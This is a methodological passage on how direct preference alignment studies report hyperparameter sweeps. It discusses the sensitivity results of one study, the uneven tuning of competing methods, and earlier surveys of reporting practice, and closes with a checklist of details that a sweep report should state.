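Khorasani and colleagues present all twelve results, the highest of which is 60.3 percent, to show sensitivity "rather than rank or select configurations". The data support that choice. The twelve scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each has a standard error of about 3.2 points from the choice of prompts alone, so twelve equally good settings could easily produce this much variation.

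The flat results are equally weak evidence that performance had reached a ceiling. The learning rates spanned only a factor of five, beta stayed at 0.05, and each setting had one seed, so the sweep had a limited chance of finding a better setting.

The study also publishes the grids used to tune the competing methods. Five of the six did best at a grid edge, although two of those five had only two values per setting, so an edge was unavoidable. The table of grids lists no search for plain DPO, the opponent in every win-rate comparison. With an 8B model, β-DPO won fewer than 9 percent of comparisons against DPO, but it used the lowest adaptation strength in a grid tested on the 1B model. The published grid therefore gives readers good reason to suspect the settings before the method.

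### What a sweep report should state

Few papers used to report how they searched for their best settings. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74 percent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent gave the number of trials and 8 percent gave the range searched.

*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) sets a higher standard. On each dataset, every optimizer got the same number of trials, either 50 or 100, each a fifth of the full training length. The winning configuration then ran at full length with three seeds. The paper reports the final score and its spread, not the best score during training.

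A report on a direct alignment sweep should state:

- the values tried for each setting, how the developers chose them, and the values of the settings they held fixed, including the optimizer, batch size and training length;
- the number of runs, including failed runs and early searches that led to a change of range;
- the score of every run, with the loss, KL and answer length where available;
- whether the best value lies at a grid edge, as *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) does for one of its learning rates;
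- which data and which measure decided the winner, and whether the final score comes from different test items;
- how many seeds each setting had, what the seed changed, and how much the scores varied;
- whether each score comes from the last checkpoint or the best one;
- how much tuning each competing method received, and over what ranges;
- for any claim of a ceiling, which other causes the developers tested and whether they retuned the settings for each test.
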